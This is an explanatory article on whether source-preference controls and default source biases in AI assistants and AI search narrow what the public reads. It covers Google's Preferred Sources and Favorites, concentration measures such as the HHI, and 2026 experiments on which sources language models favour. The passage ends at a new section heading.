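# Do source-preference features in AI assistants entrench epistemic monocultures?

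## What is a source-preference feature, and what would an epistemic monoculture be?

A source-preference feature lets a user tell an AI assistant or search engine which websites to favour, label, restrict itself to or exclude. The sites the user picks form a source list. These controls matter more now that assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's AI Mode search the web before answering many questions, and more people get news from them. According to survey figures cited in *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 10% of people across 48 countries use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

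Assistants also favour some sources when the user has stated no preference. This tendency, a default source preference, can come from the model that writes the answer, the search engine behind it, or the company's choices in building the product.

An epistemic monoculture ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) is a state in which most people's beliefs on a matter rest on the same few sources or methods, so that one error reaches nearly everyone. Lists and defaults might both push a public in that direction. A default affects everyone at once, while each list affects one person and may be offset by the next person's list.

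### How an assistant answers from the web

A language model, the text-generating program at the core of an assistant, can answer from what it absorbed in training. To answer from the web it needs retrieval, the step in which the assistant searches for documents and places them before the model. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies on how websites get into AI answers, writes the process as a chain of functions. Without the terms for time and chance, the chain looks like this:

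- A = activate(q, u, e). Given a question q, a user u and an engine e, the engine searches or does not.
- R = retrieve(q, u, W, e). If it searches, it draws a set of pages R from W, the part of the web it can reach.
- π(R) = rank(q, R, u, e). It puts those pages in order.
- (Y, C) = generate(q, top k of π(R), u, e). The model reads the top k pages and produces an answer Y with citations C.

The letter u, which appears in every line, stands for the user's state. For Martinez, that state includes language, location, history and account. A source list would also be part of it, so in principle the list can affect any step.

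ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question before searching, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, the first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After those results come in, ChatGPT may send narrower queries, for instance about one compound and a conference. If the user has switched on memory, ChatGPT may also use saved facts in the query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", runs several related searches across subtopics. Google says this lets AI answers show a wider and more diverse set of links than classic search, but that is a claim about its own product and should be checked against outside audits.

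Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. Claude can search several times before giving its final answer. In newer versions, Claude also writes and runs code that filters the results before the model reads them, so a page the search engine found can be removed before it influences the answer.

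Language models mostly do not index the web themselves. Kerche and colleagues point out that they often use search engines' programming interfaces, and so are likely to reproduce any skew those engines have. The assistant may then re-rank the results by its own criteria.

The last steps are the least clear, and citations are an imperfect record of what shaped an answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on how brands surface in AI search, notes that a system may truncate or ignore pages it has retrieved, and that a brand may enter the answer from the model's training even when its own page isn't cited. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a model often consults more pages than it cites. Martinez adds that an answer may cite a source without using it, or paraphrase one without a link. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore measures how often a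 platform selects a page separately from how much the page appears to influence the text. Even a visible link may not support its sentence. Martinez reports that when Liu and colleagues tested four early answer engines in 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. The products have changed a good deal since then, but the distinction between citation and influence still matters when citation counts are used to study influence.

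| Step | What a user's list can do | What a default can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | Nothing, if the model answers from training | Send some questions to the web and others to the model's memory |
| Query | Add site names or saved preferences to the search terms | Choose wording that suits some pages better than others |
| Retrieval | Admit only certain sites, or shut some out | Limit the pool to what the search provider has indexed |
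| Ranking | Move chosen sites up | Apply the provider's and the company's own ranking factors |
| Selection and writing | Tell the model to rely on certain sites | Lean on some retrieved pages and pass over others |
| Citation | Put a label on chosen sites | Decide which of the consulted pages get a link |

Source-preference features thus differ greatly in how much they control which sources an assistant uses. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to as many as 100 web domains, or block as many as 100. Anthropic offers developers both kinds of list but rejects a request that uses them together. These lists filter pages at retrieval, so pages from excluded domains never reach the model. By contrast, 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* reported that Google's Preferred Sources began in AI answers in May 2026 as a badge on chosen sites that already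 appeared there.

Even the strictest list leaves the default selection process in place. A search engine still ranks pages from the 100 permitted domains, and the model still picks which to use. When the model answers from training without searching, the list has no effect.

### From crops to beliefs

In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop species in a field at a time. This is efficient, but it leaves the whole field vulnerable to a single pest. Computer security researchers adopted the analogy long ago, and writers on finance applied it to lenders whose credit models all failed together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled the idea mathematically and found that a monoculture can do harm even without an outside shock like a pest, which the farming analogy does not suggest.

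In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second candidate on the list because its rival has already hired the first. With an independent ranking, its first choice would often still be available, and when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in that same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire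 better candidates if both used human evaluators.

The welfare loss from monoculture appears to be small in some markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, while leaving other models of monoculture open. Whether people are worse off when many of them share a tool therefore depends on what they use it for and how much an independent second opinion would have been worth.

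A monoculture can also arise when people use different tools that share components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues (2022) with a measure of "outcome homogenization", the extent to which separate systems built on the same components reject the same individuals. Similarly, a user who consults two rival chatbots may get less of a second opinion than it seems if both use the same search provider or learned from much the same text.

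Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extended the idea from decisions to knowledge. In science, they distinguish a monoculture of knowing, in which one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the rest, from a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint crowds out the rest. Their example of the first predates chatbots. When social scientists moved their studies online, self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easy to run on a website. Scientists in such a field may suffer an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing that they are testing the full range of hypotheses when they are testing only the ones their tools can handle. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the worry to retrieval, because the knowledge an AI agent produces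 depends on the information it finds. A public could therefore read hundreds of outlets and still have a monoculture of method if one ranking formula chose them all.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) sets out three conditions for an epistemic monoculture: AI models must err systematically, their errors must be similar, and people must adopt those errors. Spiro tested three models, all well behind the current ones (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. He also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for everyone's drift towards the truth, he found no clear sign that the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models'.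 However, this test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters, who beat all three models, are among the people one would least expect to copy them. Spiro's conditions still apply well to sources. An audit can show that assistants cite few outlets, but showing that the public's beliefs come to rest on those outlets requires separate evidence.

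### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably for the danger of choosing one's own sources. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, so its members don't hear the other side. An echo chamber is a social structure that teaches its members to distrust outside voices. They may hear the other side daily, but they have been given reasons in advance to dismiss it.

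Filtering is acceptable in itself on this account, because the world has too many bad sources, but the sources that remain may not cover enough. Nguyen imagines a social network made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would learn everything about new opera from them but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism. A source list can have the same gaps even when every source on it is good, so checking each source individually would not reveal the problem. One cause of such bubbles is selective exposure, people's tendency to choose information that agrees with what they already think.

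Agreement inside a bubble also misleads. Nguyen borrows from Wittgenstein the picture of a man who leafs through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. His next case is subtler. Suppose someone believes in the Paleo diet and gathers a circle of advisers precisely because they believe in it too. Every adviser may have reached that view independently, and their unanimity on Paleo still ought to count for far less than it would in a group assembled on some other basis, since the way he chose them guaranteed it. An assistant's answer that five hand-picked sites agree has the same weakness when the user picked them for their views. (Shared opinion isn't always worthless, and Nguyen grants as much: laypeople and scientists who defer to climate specialists have good reasons for their choice of whom to trust.)

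Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Showing people the sources they are missing can end a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members already expect hostile outsiders to say such things. The same list of source preferences can therefore reflect either one. A user who names three favourite newspapers out of habit may have created a bubble that one extra link would end. But if a user blocks every outlet of a certain kind because a trusted commentator called them liars, the distrust comes from an echo chamber, not from the feature.

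Neither structure is a monoculture. Ten million people could be badly informed in ten thousand different bubbles without any single error reaching most of them. Conversely, people across a country might get their news from the same three respected outlets, distrust nobody, and make the same mistakes.

### One reader and the whole public

Two quantities need separate names here. Within-user diversity is how varied the sources or views are that one person receives. Population diversity is how varied they are once everyone's answers are pooled. A standard measure from competition policy serves for both. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, takes each outlet's percentage share, squares it and adds up the squares:

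HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI runs from near 0, when many small outlets divide the attention, to 10,000, when one outlet has it all. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of outlets, the number of equally used outlets that would produce the same concentration. Because the HHI squares each outlet's share, large shares count heavily, and the effective number can be far from a plain count. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) identifies 215 owners of digital news outlets in the United Kingdom and only 26 in Türkiye, but the British market is more concentrated (an HHI of 1,877 against 1,360) because the BBC holds 40% of the traffic. The effective number of owners is 5.3 in the United Kingdom and 7.4 in Türkiye.

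Suppose now that there are four outlets, and that everyone's answers draw on them in one of four ways.

| Pattern of use | Effective outlets per person | Effective outlets in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses all four equally | 4 | 4 |
| Each quarter of users takes 70% from a different favourite and 10% from each other outlet | 1.9 | 4 |
| A default gives everyone 70% from the same outlet and 10% from each other outlet | 1.9 | 1.9 |
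| 70% of users pick the same favourite, and 10% pick each of the others | 1.9 | 2.9 |

With four equal shares of 25%, the HHI is 4 × 625 = 2,500, or 4 effective outlets. A person who takes 70% of their reading from a favourite and 10% from each of the others has an HHI of 4,900 + 3 × 100 = 5,200, or 1.9 effective outlets. When the favourites are evenly spread, each outlet gets 70% of the reading of a quarter of the users and 10% of everyone else's. That is 25% of the pool, so the pool is as diverse as if nobody had a favourite. In the bottom row, the popular outlet gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52% of the pool and the others get 16% each, so the HHI is 3,472.

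A little algebra shows what drives the pool. If f₁ to f₄ are the fractions of users who favour each outlet, the pooled HHI in this example is always

1,600 + 3,600 × (f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + f₄²)

The sum in brackets is the chance that two users picked at random have the same favourite. It is 0.25 when favourites are evenly spread, 0.52 when most people pick the same one, and 1 under the shared default. Each person's reading is equally narrow in all three cases. Personal lists can therefore narrow each person's reading without creating a monoculture, but the more alike the lists are, the closer they come to creating one. A default that treats all users the same way is the extreme case, equivalent to everyone having the same list.

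Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of research teams. Each team faces a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. In every round, a team copies a more successful neighbour, tries a change of its own or asks an AI tool. When the tool gave every team the same advice, the community converged too early and did worse in the long run, except where the problem split neatly into parts and teams used the tool in moderation. Advice tailored to each team's situation could raise the community's diversity and helped under a wider range of conditions. The analogy with source lists is only partial, because the simulated tool tailors its advice to the problem a team is working on, while a source list tailors answers to whom the reader trusts. If most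 readers trust the same famous names, personal settings will produce something close to uniform advice.

Each figure is misleading without the other. When people are weighted equally, the pooled HHI can never exceed the average individual HHI, so on its own it tends to look reassuring. For this reason, Carragher and Carley compute the index for each AI system separately before averaging. The individual figure, in turn, can hide how much people's sources overlap. Kerche and colleagues cite research on search engines in which single pages of results contained fairly diverse sources, but the results of many queries, taken together, converged on a smaller set of high-traffic sites. If an engine showed everybody the same ten outlets in equal measure, each reader would have ten effective outlets, which sounds healthy, but the entire public would also have only ten, out of the thousands that exist.

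### Outlets, owners and viewpoints

The index depends on which units it is calculated over. If two of the four outlets belong to one company, a person who reads all four equally still has 4 effective outlets but only 2.7 effective owners. Using data on 9,761 outlets and 77 countries, Carragher and Carley found that the owner-level HHI was a median 1.30 times the outlet-level HHI. Owner-level figures also depend on what counts as a single owner. They count all of a country's state-controlled outlets as having one owner, reasoning that counting them separately would make the market look more competitive than it is.

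A third option is to count viewpoints. If three of the four outlets take one side of a dispute and the fourth takes the other, the same evenly divided reader has 1.6 effective viewpoints. Viewpoints can also outnumber outlets or owners, because one newspaper may print opposing columns and two papers under one owner may disagree. Viewpoints have no register like the one for domain names, so a researcher must first decide what counts as a separate view. Most audits count domains, which are easy to read off a link.

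## What happens to an answer when a user names trusted sources?

The effect of a list of trusted sites depends on the step at which the product applies it, and can range from a badge on a link to the exclusion of most of the web. The people who ask for such lists may want something fairly modest. In *Add ability for users to include trusted reference websites*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user asked for a setting that would make the assistant look first at medical references the user had approved, such as PubMed (a US government database of biomedical papers), the Mayo Clinic and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. The user complained that without such a setting, nobody could be sure ChatGPT was drawing on the best information, and checking its answers against known references took time.

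This user chose sources for their quality rather than their side in a dispute. The effect of such a list on diversity depends heavily on the site. PubMed is a single domain, so an answer that cites nothing else has an HHI of 10,000 when measured by domain. But PubMed indexes papers from thousands of journals, including weak studies, and those papers often disagree. An answer that cites only one commentator's website has the same HHI, even though that site offers far less variety.

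### Five kinds of control

The table uses the letters from Martinez's chain (W for the reachable web, R for the retrieved pages, k for the number of pages the model reads, Y for the answer, and C for its citations) and adds L for the sites on a user's list. The controls are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, though the strength of a written instruction varies from one answer to the next.

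| Control | What it changes | What the user no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The display of C: links to sites in L get a badge, while R, the ranking and Y stay as they were | Nothing |
| Written instruction or saved memory | The search query, the model's choice among the retrieved pages, or neither | Pages the model passed over because of the instruction |
| Ranking boost | The order of R: pages from L gain some points | Pages that slip below the top k |
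| Block list | The pool: W without L | Everything on the blocked sites |
| Restriction | The pool: only the part of W that lies in L | Everything on all other sites |

A feature that only labels the user's trusted sources cannot narrow an answer, because the assistant adds the labels after the model has written the answer. The labels can only affect which links the reader follows.

A boost is harder to judge, because its effect depends on its size and on where the favourite would have ranked anyway. Suppose the model reads the five top-ranked pages, and eight pages have relevance scores of 90, 86, 82, 78, 74, 70, 66 and 62. The page from the user's favourite site is seventh, with 66. A boost of 5 points lifts it to 71 and sixth place, so the model still doesn't read it. A boost of 10 lifts it to 76 and fifth place, and the page that scored 74 drops out. If the favourite had started in third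 place, the same boost would have changed the order but not which five pages the model read. The user can see that the favourite was included but can't tell which page it replaced. A product can avoid dropping other pages by adding extra places for favourites.

Block lists and restrictions both limit the pool of sources, but restrictions exclude far more. Blocking ten sites leaves the rest of the web open, including sites the user has never heard of, while allowing only ten shuts out every unfamiliar site along with the bad ones. A restriction can therefore produce an epistemic bubble even when the user distrusts nobody.

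Written preferences are the least predictable, because an instruction such as "prefer official statistics" reaches the model as text alongside the question, and no fixed rule guarantees that the model will follow it. ChatGPT can also work saved memories into its search queries, so a remembered liking for one newspaper could change which pages come back, perhaps long after the user has forgotten mentioning it. Google has tried to make this kind of influence visible in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) describes a control, announced in August 2026, that lets people say in their own words which topics or links they want more or less of. Some cards in the feed carry the label "You asked to see", which separates articles the reader requested from those Google inferred the reader would like, according to PPC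 Land (2026), a trade site covering search marketing. An assistant could use a similar label to show when a stated preference, rather than a default, brought in a source.

### Google's Preferred Sources, now Favorites

Google's feature matters partly because of its scale. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PPC Land, so even a small boost there could affect many answers.

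The feature began in ordinary search, as an experiment for English-language users in the United States and India. In June 2025, Thompson (2025) explained in *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience* that people who opted in could tap a star beside Top Stories, the box of news articles in Google's results, and pick sites that published fresh content. Articles from those sites would be labelled and appear in addition to other results. Google opened Preferred Sources to everyone in the two countries on 12 August. Osborn (2025) wrote in *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* that chosen sites would now appear more often in Top Stories or in a separate section called "From your sources", and that users would still see other sites. Google set no limit on the number of choices, and over half of the early testers had picked four or more.

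Google made Preferred Sources available to English-language users worldwide in December 2025, when people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sites, according to *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English* (2025). On 30 April 2026 Google extended it to all supported languages, and *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) put the count at over 200,000. On 27 May it reached AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places among its search results, and Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* put the count at more than 345,000.

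In August, Google made choosing sources easier by releasing a button that publishers can put on their own pages, so that readers can add a site without going through Google's settings. By then, Loew wrote, people had chosen more than 600,000 sites. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*, based on a user's video, that in October Google tested a "Source preferences" button in the sidebar that lists AI Mode's citations.

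Google announced Favorites on 1 December 2026 (Loew, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*, 2026). The feature merges Preferred Sources with the follow button in Discover. According to the announcement, existing choices carry over automatically in both directions (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow*, 2026). For example, someone who followed the website Android Authority in Discover but never made it a preferred source will now also have it as a favourite in Top Stories, AI Overviews and AI Mode (Keverenge, *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, 2026).

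*Catch up with the creators and publishers you care about on Discover*, Google's announcement of following in Discover, described the feature as a way to see more of a publisher's or creator's articles, YouTube videos and social posts. A person might follow a channel because it is funny. Since the merger, that follow also counts as a preference when the same person asks AI Mode a factual question, even though they never said they trusted the channel for facts.

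Users also cannot limit a choice by subject. Google accepts domains and subdomains but not folders within a site. As PPC Land points out, this means a reader often cannot choose a newspaper's food section without its politics. The reader can separate them only if the publisher runs them on different subdomains.

Google also infers some preferences from what people pay for. It announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI Mode and AI Overviews would highlight links from a user's news subscriptions. Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described a system that treats sites a user subscribes to as preferred sources. A reader can therefore gain preferred sources without opening the settings page.

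### Does a favourite only get a badge, or does it appear more often?

At launch in May 2026, choosing a trusted source on Google only added a badge to that site's links in AI answers, though 9to5Google reported that Google was working on using people's choices as a ranking signal in its AI features. The search consultant Marie Haynes, quoted by Search Engine Journal, took the launch to mean that a chosen site was more likely to be seen in AI answers. But as late as August, according to PPC Land, Google was telling publishers that a chosen site was more likely to appear in Top Stories, whereas its links in AI answers could carry the badge.

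Google now tells website owners that when a user makes their site a favourite, its content is "more likely to appear as a supporting link" in AI Mode and AI Overviews. So choosing a site also affects which links appear, whereas before it only marked links that would have been there anyway.

Google has not said whether a user's choice of sources also changes the words of the answer. It could produce more links to a favourite in at least two ways. It could move the site up before the model reads the search results, which would let the site's content shape the text. Or it could have the model write much the same text and then prefer the user's sites when it picks pages to link to. Google's explanation of its system is consistent with both. *AI features and your website* describes models that identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so some of the linked pages may not have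 been available to the model when it began writing.

How much favourites could narrow users' views depends a good deal on when they enter the process. If they enter early, two people with different lists may get different accounts of the same event. If they enter late, the two may read nearly the same account with different suggestions for further reading, which would hardly affect a reader who never clicks.

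An outsider could investigate this by asking the same question with different source lists and comparing the answers. The tester would need several accounts that differ only in their favourites, and would have to ask each question many times on each account because AI answers vary from run to run. If the links changed with the list but the wording varied no more than it does between runs with the same list, the late route would be the likelier explanation. A change in the claims themselves would point to the early route. Outside researchers have had little time to run such tests, since Google announced Favorites only on 1 December 2026.

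Google has also not said how large the boost is, or whether a favourite gets an extra link or takes another site's place. The only guidance on size is indirect and comes from John Mueller, who speaks for Google on search. According to Search Engine Journal, he said around the time of the May launch that Preferred Sources works alongside the ranking systems and does not override them. The boost then applied only to Top Stories. If the same holds for AI answers, a relevant page from another site should still rank above an irrelevant page from a favourite.

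A favourite may also be missing from AI answers altogether. To be eligible as a favourite there, a site must be included in Google's generative AI features, and its owner may have opted out. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced that it was testing a switch that lets owners keep their content from appearing in those answers or informing them. A reader could therefore name a newspaper as a favourite and get answers that never draw on it, because the newspaper had opted out.

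### What the usage figures leave out

The figure that rose from 90,000 to 600,000 in eight months counts distinct sites, so it is compatible with almost any degree of concentration in people's choices. As PPC Land notes, a blog that one person picked adds as much to the total as a newspaper that a million people picked. If choices were spread evenly over 600,000 sites, the effective number of favourites would be 600,000. If half of all choices went to one site and the rest were spread evenly over the others, the HHI would be just over 50² = 2,500, and the effective number would be about 4.

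Google's growth figure is also unclear. According to Keverenge, the company says usage of Preferred Sources grew more than sevenfold in 2026. "Usage" might mean people, choices, clicks or, again, the number of sites. Seven times the nearly 90,000 sites counted in December 2025 is about 630,000, which is plausible for a count that had already passed 600,000 in August. If "usage" means sites, we would learn nothing new from the growth figure about how many people use the feature.

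PPC Land also notes that Google has not published how many readers have chosen sources, how many sites the typical reader has chosen, how often a badge appears per thousand searches, or how much of a chosen publisher's Google traffic comes through the feature. Publishers can't work this out themselves because Search Console, Google's tool for showing site owners their search traffic, has no separate figures for preferred sources. Google does report that people click through to a preferred source twice as often, which matters for whether lists reinforce themselves over time, but it doesn't give the baseline.

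The most useful missing number for the monoculture question is how much people's lists overlap. The overlap may be fairly large, because readers have to know that a publication exists before they can choose it. PPC Land therefore argues that the feature confirms existing loyalties and offers comparatively little to new or small sites. The button for publishers' pages probably strengthens this effect, because it reaches people who are already reading the site. But Google says people's choices range from local blogs to global news outlets, and a small site can have loyal readers too. We can't tell how similar the lists are without data on how those choices are distributed.

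### Other products

You.com, an AI search company, gives its users more forceful tools, which it describes in a help page titled *Trusted Source Management*. A sidebar lists the sources behind an answer, and the user can sort them, for instance to see which domains the answer used most. A thumbs-up gives a page or domain priority in later answers in the same conversation. Clicking an X removes a page or a whole domain from the current answer and blocks it from future ones. The user then clicks "Save & Regenerate" to get a new answer based on these choices. The company gives PubMed as an example of a source to prioritise for medical research, and warns that removing too many sources may keep the model from answering comprehensively.

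A Google user picks favourite sources before asking, often with no particular question in mind, while a You.com user can judge the sources after reading the answer they led to. This helps someone checking quality, who can remove a dubious page and see whether the conclusion still holds. But a user who dislikes a conclusion can use the same controls to remove the pages that support it and try again.

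Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, lets users choose whose work should influence its AI's responses. Jantzi explains in *Using Source Filtering to Customize Your AI Experience* that users tick authors and content creators, and that the selection applies to all of their conversations. Jantzi advises selecting fewer, more trusted sources to get highly focused and personalised responses, a practice You.com warns its users about. Jantzi's advice may suit religious questions, since a person asking one may want to know what a particular tradition teaches, and a broad sample of opinion would not answer that. It would suit a question about vaccines much less well, yet the same short list still applies when the user changes the subject.

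Choosing authors also gives finer control than choosing domains, since one site may publish writers who disagree. But Gloo's users can pick only from the sources that Gloo makes available, so a narrow answer could result from the user's choices, the company's catalogue or both.

The same question of who chose the list arises with domain filters from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are among the strictest controls on the market, but the companies offer them to developers, not directly to users. A hospital that builds a chatbot on one of these companies' models could limit its searches to a few dozen medical sites. The filter would be a source-preference feature if each patient could edit the list. If the hospital fixed the list, every patient would get the same restriction without having chosen it, and from the patient's side it would be a default source preference.

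## Which sources do models favour when the user has named none?

When a user has named no sources, default source preferences decide which ones an answer draws on. Audits of finished products have trouble separating the model's part in this from the search engine's, since both affect which links appear. Experimenters can isolate the model by giving it fixed documents and changing only the name of the source. If its choices then change, the name must have made the difference. Three experiments published in 2026 use this idea, and all three found clear preferences that many models share. ("Preference" here means a pattern in a model's choices and implies nothing about attitudes.)

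### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers: OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model two short news stories with the same substance in different words, each attributed to a named outlet. They told the model to act as a news editor and pick the story that better met journalistic standards. The main news test covered 60 outlets from the left, right and centre of American politics. Similar tests used paraphrased research abstracts labelled with journals or conferences (50 in total) and products labelled with online shops (70 in total).

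A source's score is the share of its comparisons that it won:

P(s) = comparisons won by s ÷ all comparisons involving s

A model that judged only the text would give every source a score of about 50%, so the standard deviation of the scores shows how much the names matter. With 60 outlets, a model that ranked them strictly and always picked the higher one would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is roughly the maximum. In the political news test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached 21 points and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini reached 18. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in much the same order. Khan and colleagues suggest that this agreement comes from training on much of the same web text.

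The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. This looks like a reasonable preference for expertise. Subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

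Other preferences are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Several models treated a source differently depending on whether the same age was written as "established in" a certain year or as a number of "years old". Models often recognise a source by how its name looks, so Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could gain trust by choosing a similar name.

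The sources a model says it prefers are a poor guide to the ones it will choose. When Khan and colleagues asked Mistral's Ministral-8B to compare shops directly, its scores had a spread of 28.8 points, close to a strict ranking. When it had to choose between products, the spread fell to 0.4, so the shop's name made almost no difference. Most models had stronger preferences when asked directly, and the order of the sources sometimes changed too. Auditors therefore need to test a model on the task people will use it for.

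### Labels on political news

For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. The model saw all three articles about an event and chose one. The researchers repeated this under six conditions: with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, with an instruction not to favour any outlet, and with three different swaps of names between articles.

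Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and a right-leaning article did better when it carried the name of one of those outlets. The names added to a skew against right-leaning stories. This makes it harder to infer political bias from a model's preference for left-leaning newspapers, since the model may be responding to their reputation as much as to the views in their articles. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used a separate collection of news articles from 2024, also found that models consistently cited left-leaning sources more.

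Telling the models to disregard their preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Prompts did work in another of Khan's tests, where models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product, so it seems easier to get a model to follow a criterion than to ignore a name. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to prioritise fast delivery, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

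### When two sources contradict each other

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines how models respond when sources disagree about a fact. The study tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The people, places and events were all fictional, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers took this material from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and altered individual details to create contradictions.

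Each of the 7,440 test cases consisted of two tables that differed in a single fact. In one example, both tables described a fictional Sarah Kim, but one gave her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to say which date was right. Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability it gave to answer A when neither table had a source, then added sources and measured again:

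preference score = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 55% when no sources are shown. If the probability rises to 70% when that date is attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, the score is 15 points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for one date. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour a table based on its position.

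All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals, including social media users, last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above all individuals. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Models also tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

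Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" in case the models had no good reason to choose either date and did so only because the test forced them to. Most models gave this option a low probability, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources. The test leaves out reasoning and ordinary written answers, though. An assistant writing a paragraph could report both dates and the source of each.

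### How repetition reverses the ranking

The preference for official sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented that claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference score |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
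| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, both from one user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim when a second table repeated it, whether the table came from a second user or was a copy of the first user's. The copy moved the models almost as much as the second user's table, even though a copy adds no evidence and a second user's report may. When one table named both users, the models stuck with the government's claim. They were responding mainly to repeated text and gave little weight to how many people supported a claim.

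People show a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect. They tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen it before. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing cognitive biases in language models, cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a medium-sized effect in people, of half a standard deviation. But repetition does not affect every model in every setting. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), models read a simulated social media feed and later rated statements from it. They showed four patterns, and some did not rate repeated statements as truer. Rating one statement is a different task from settling a conflict between two, so both results may be right.

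Repetition matters for web search because dozens of sites may carry the same agency report or press release. An assistant that retrieves several copies could mistake one source for several, like Nguyen's man who grows more confident with each identical newspaper. Removing exact duplicates before the model reads them would help, but reworded copies are harder to detect.

Schuster and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of repetition. Telling models to weigh the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition helped somewhat, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. They trained a copy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original had before anything was repeated. In a test that set a government source against a repeated claim with no source, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition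 by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

### Choosing from real search results

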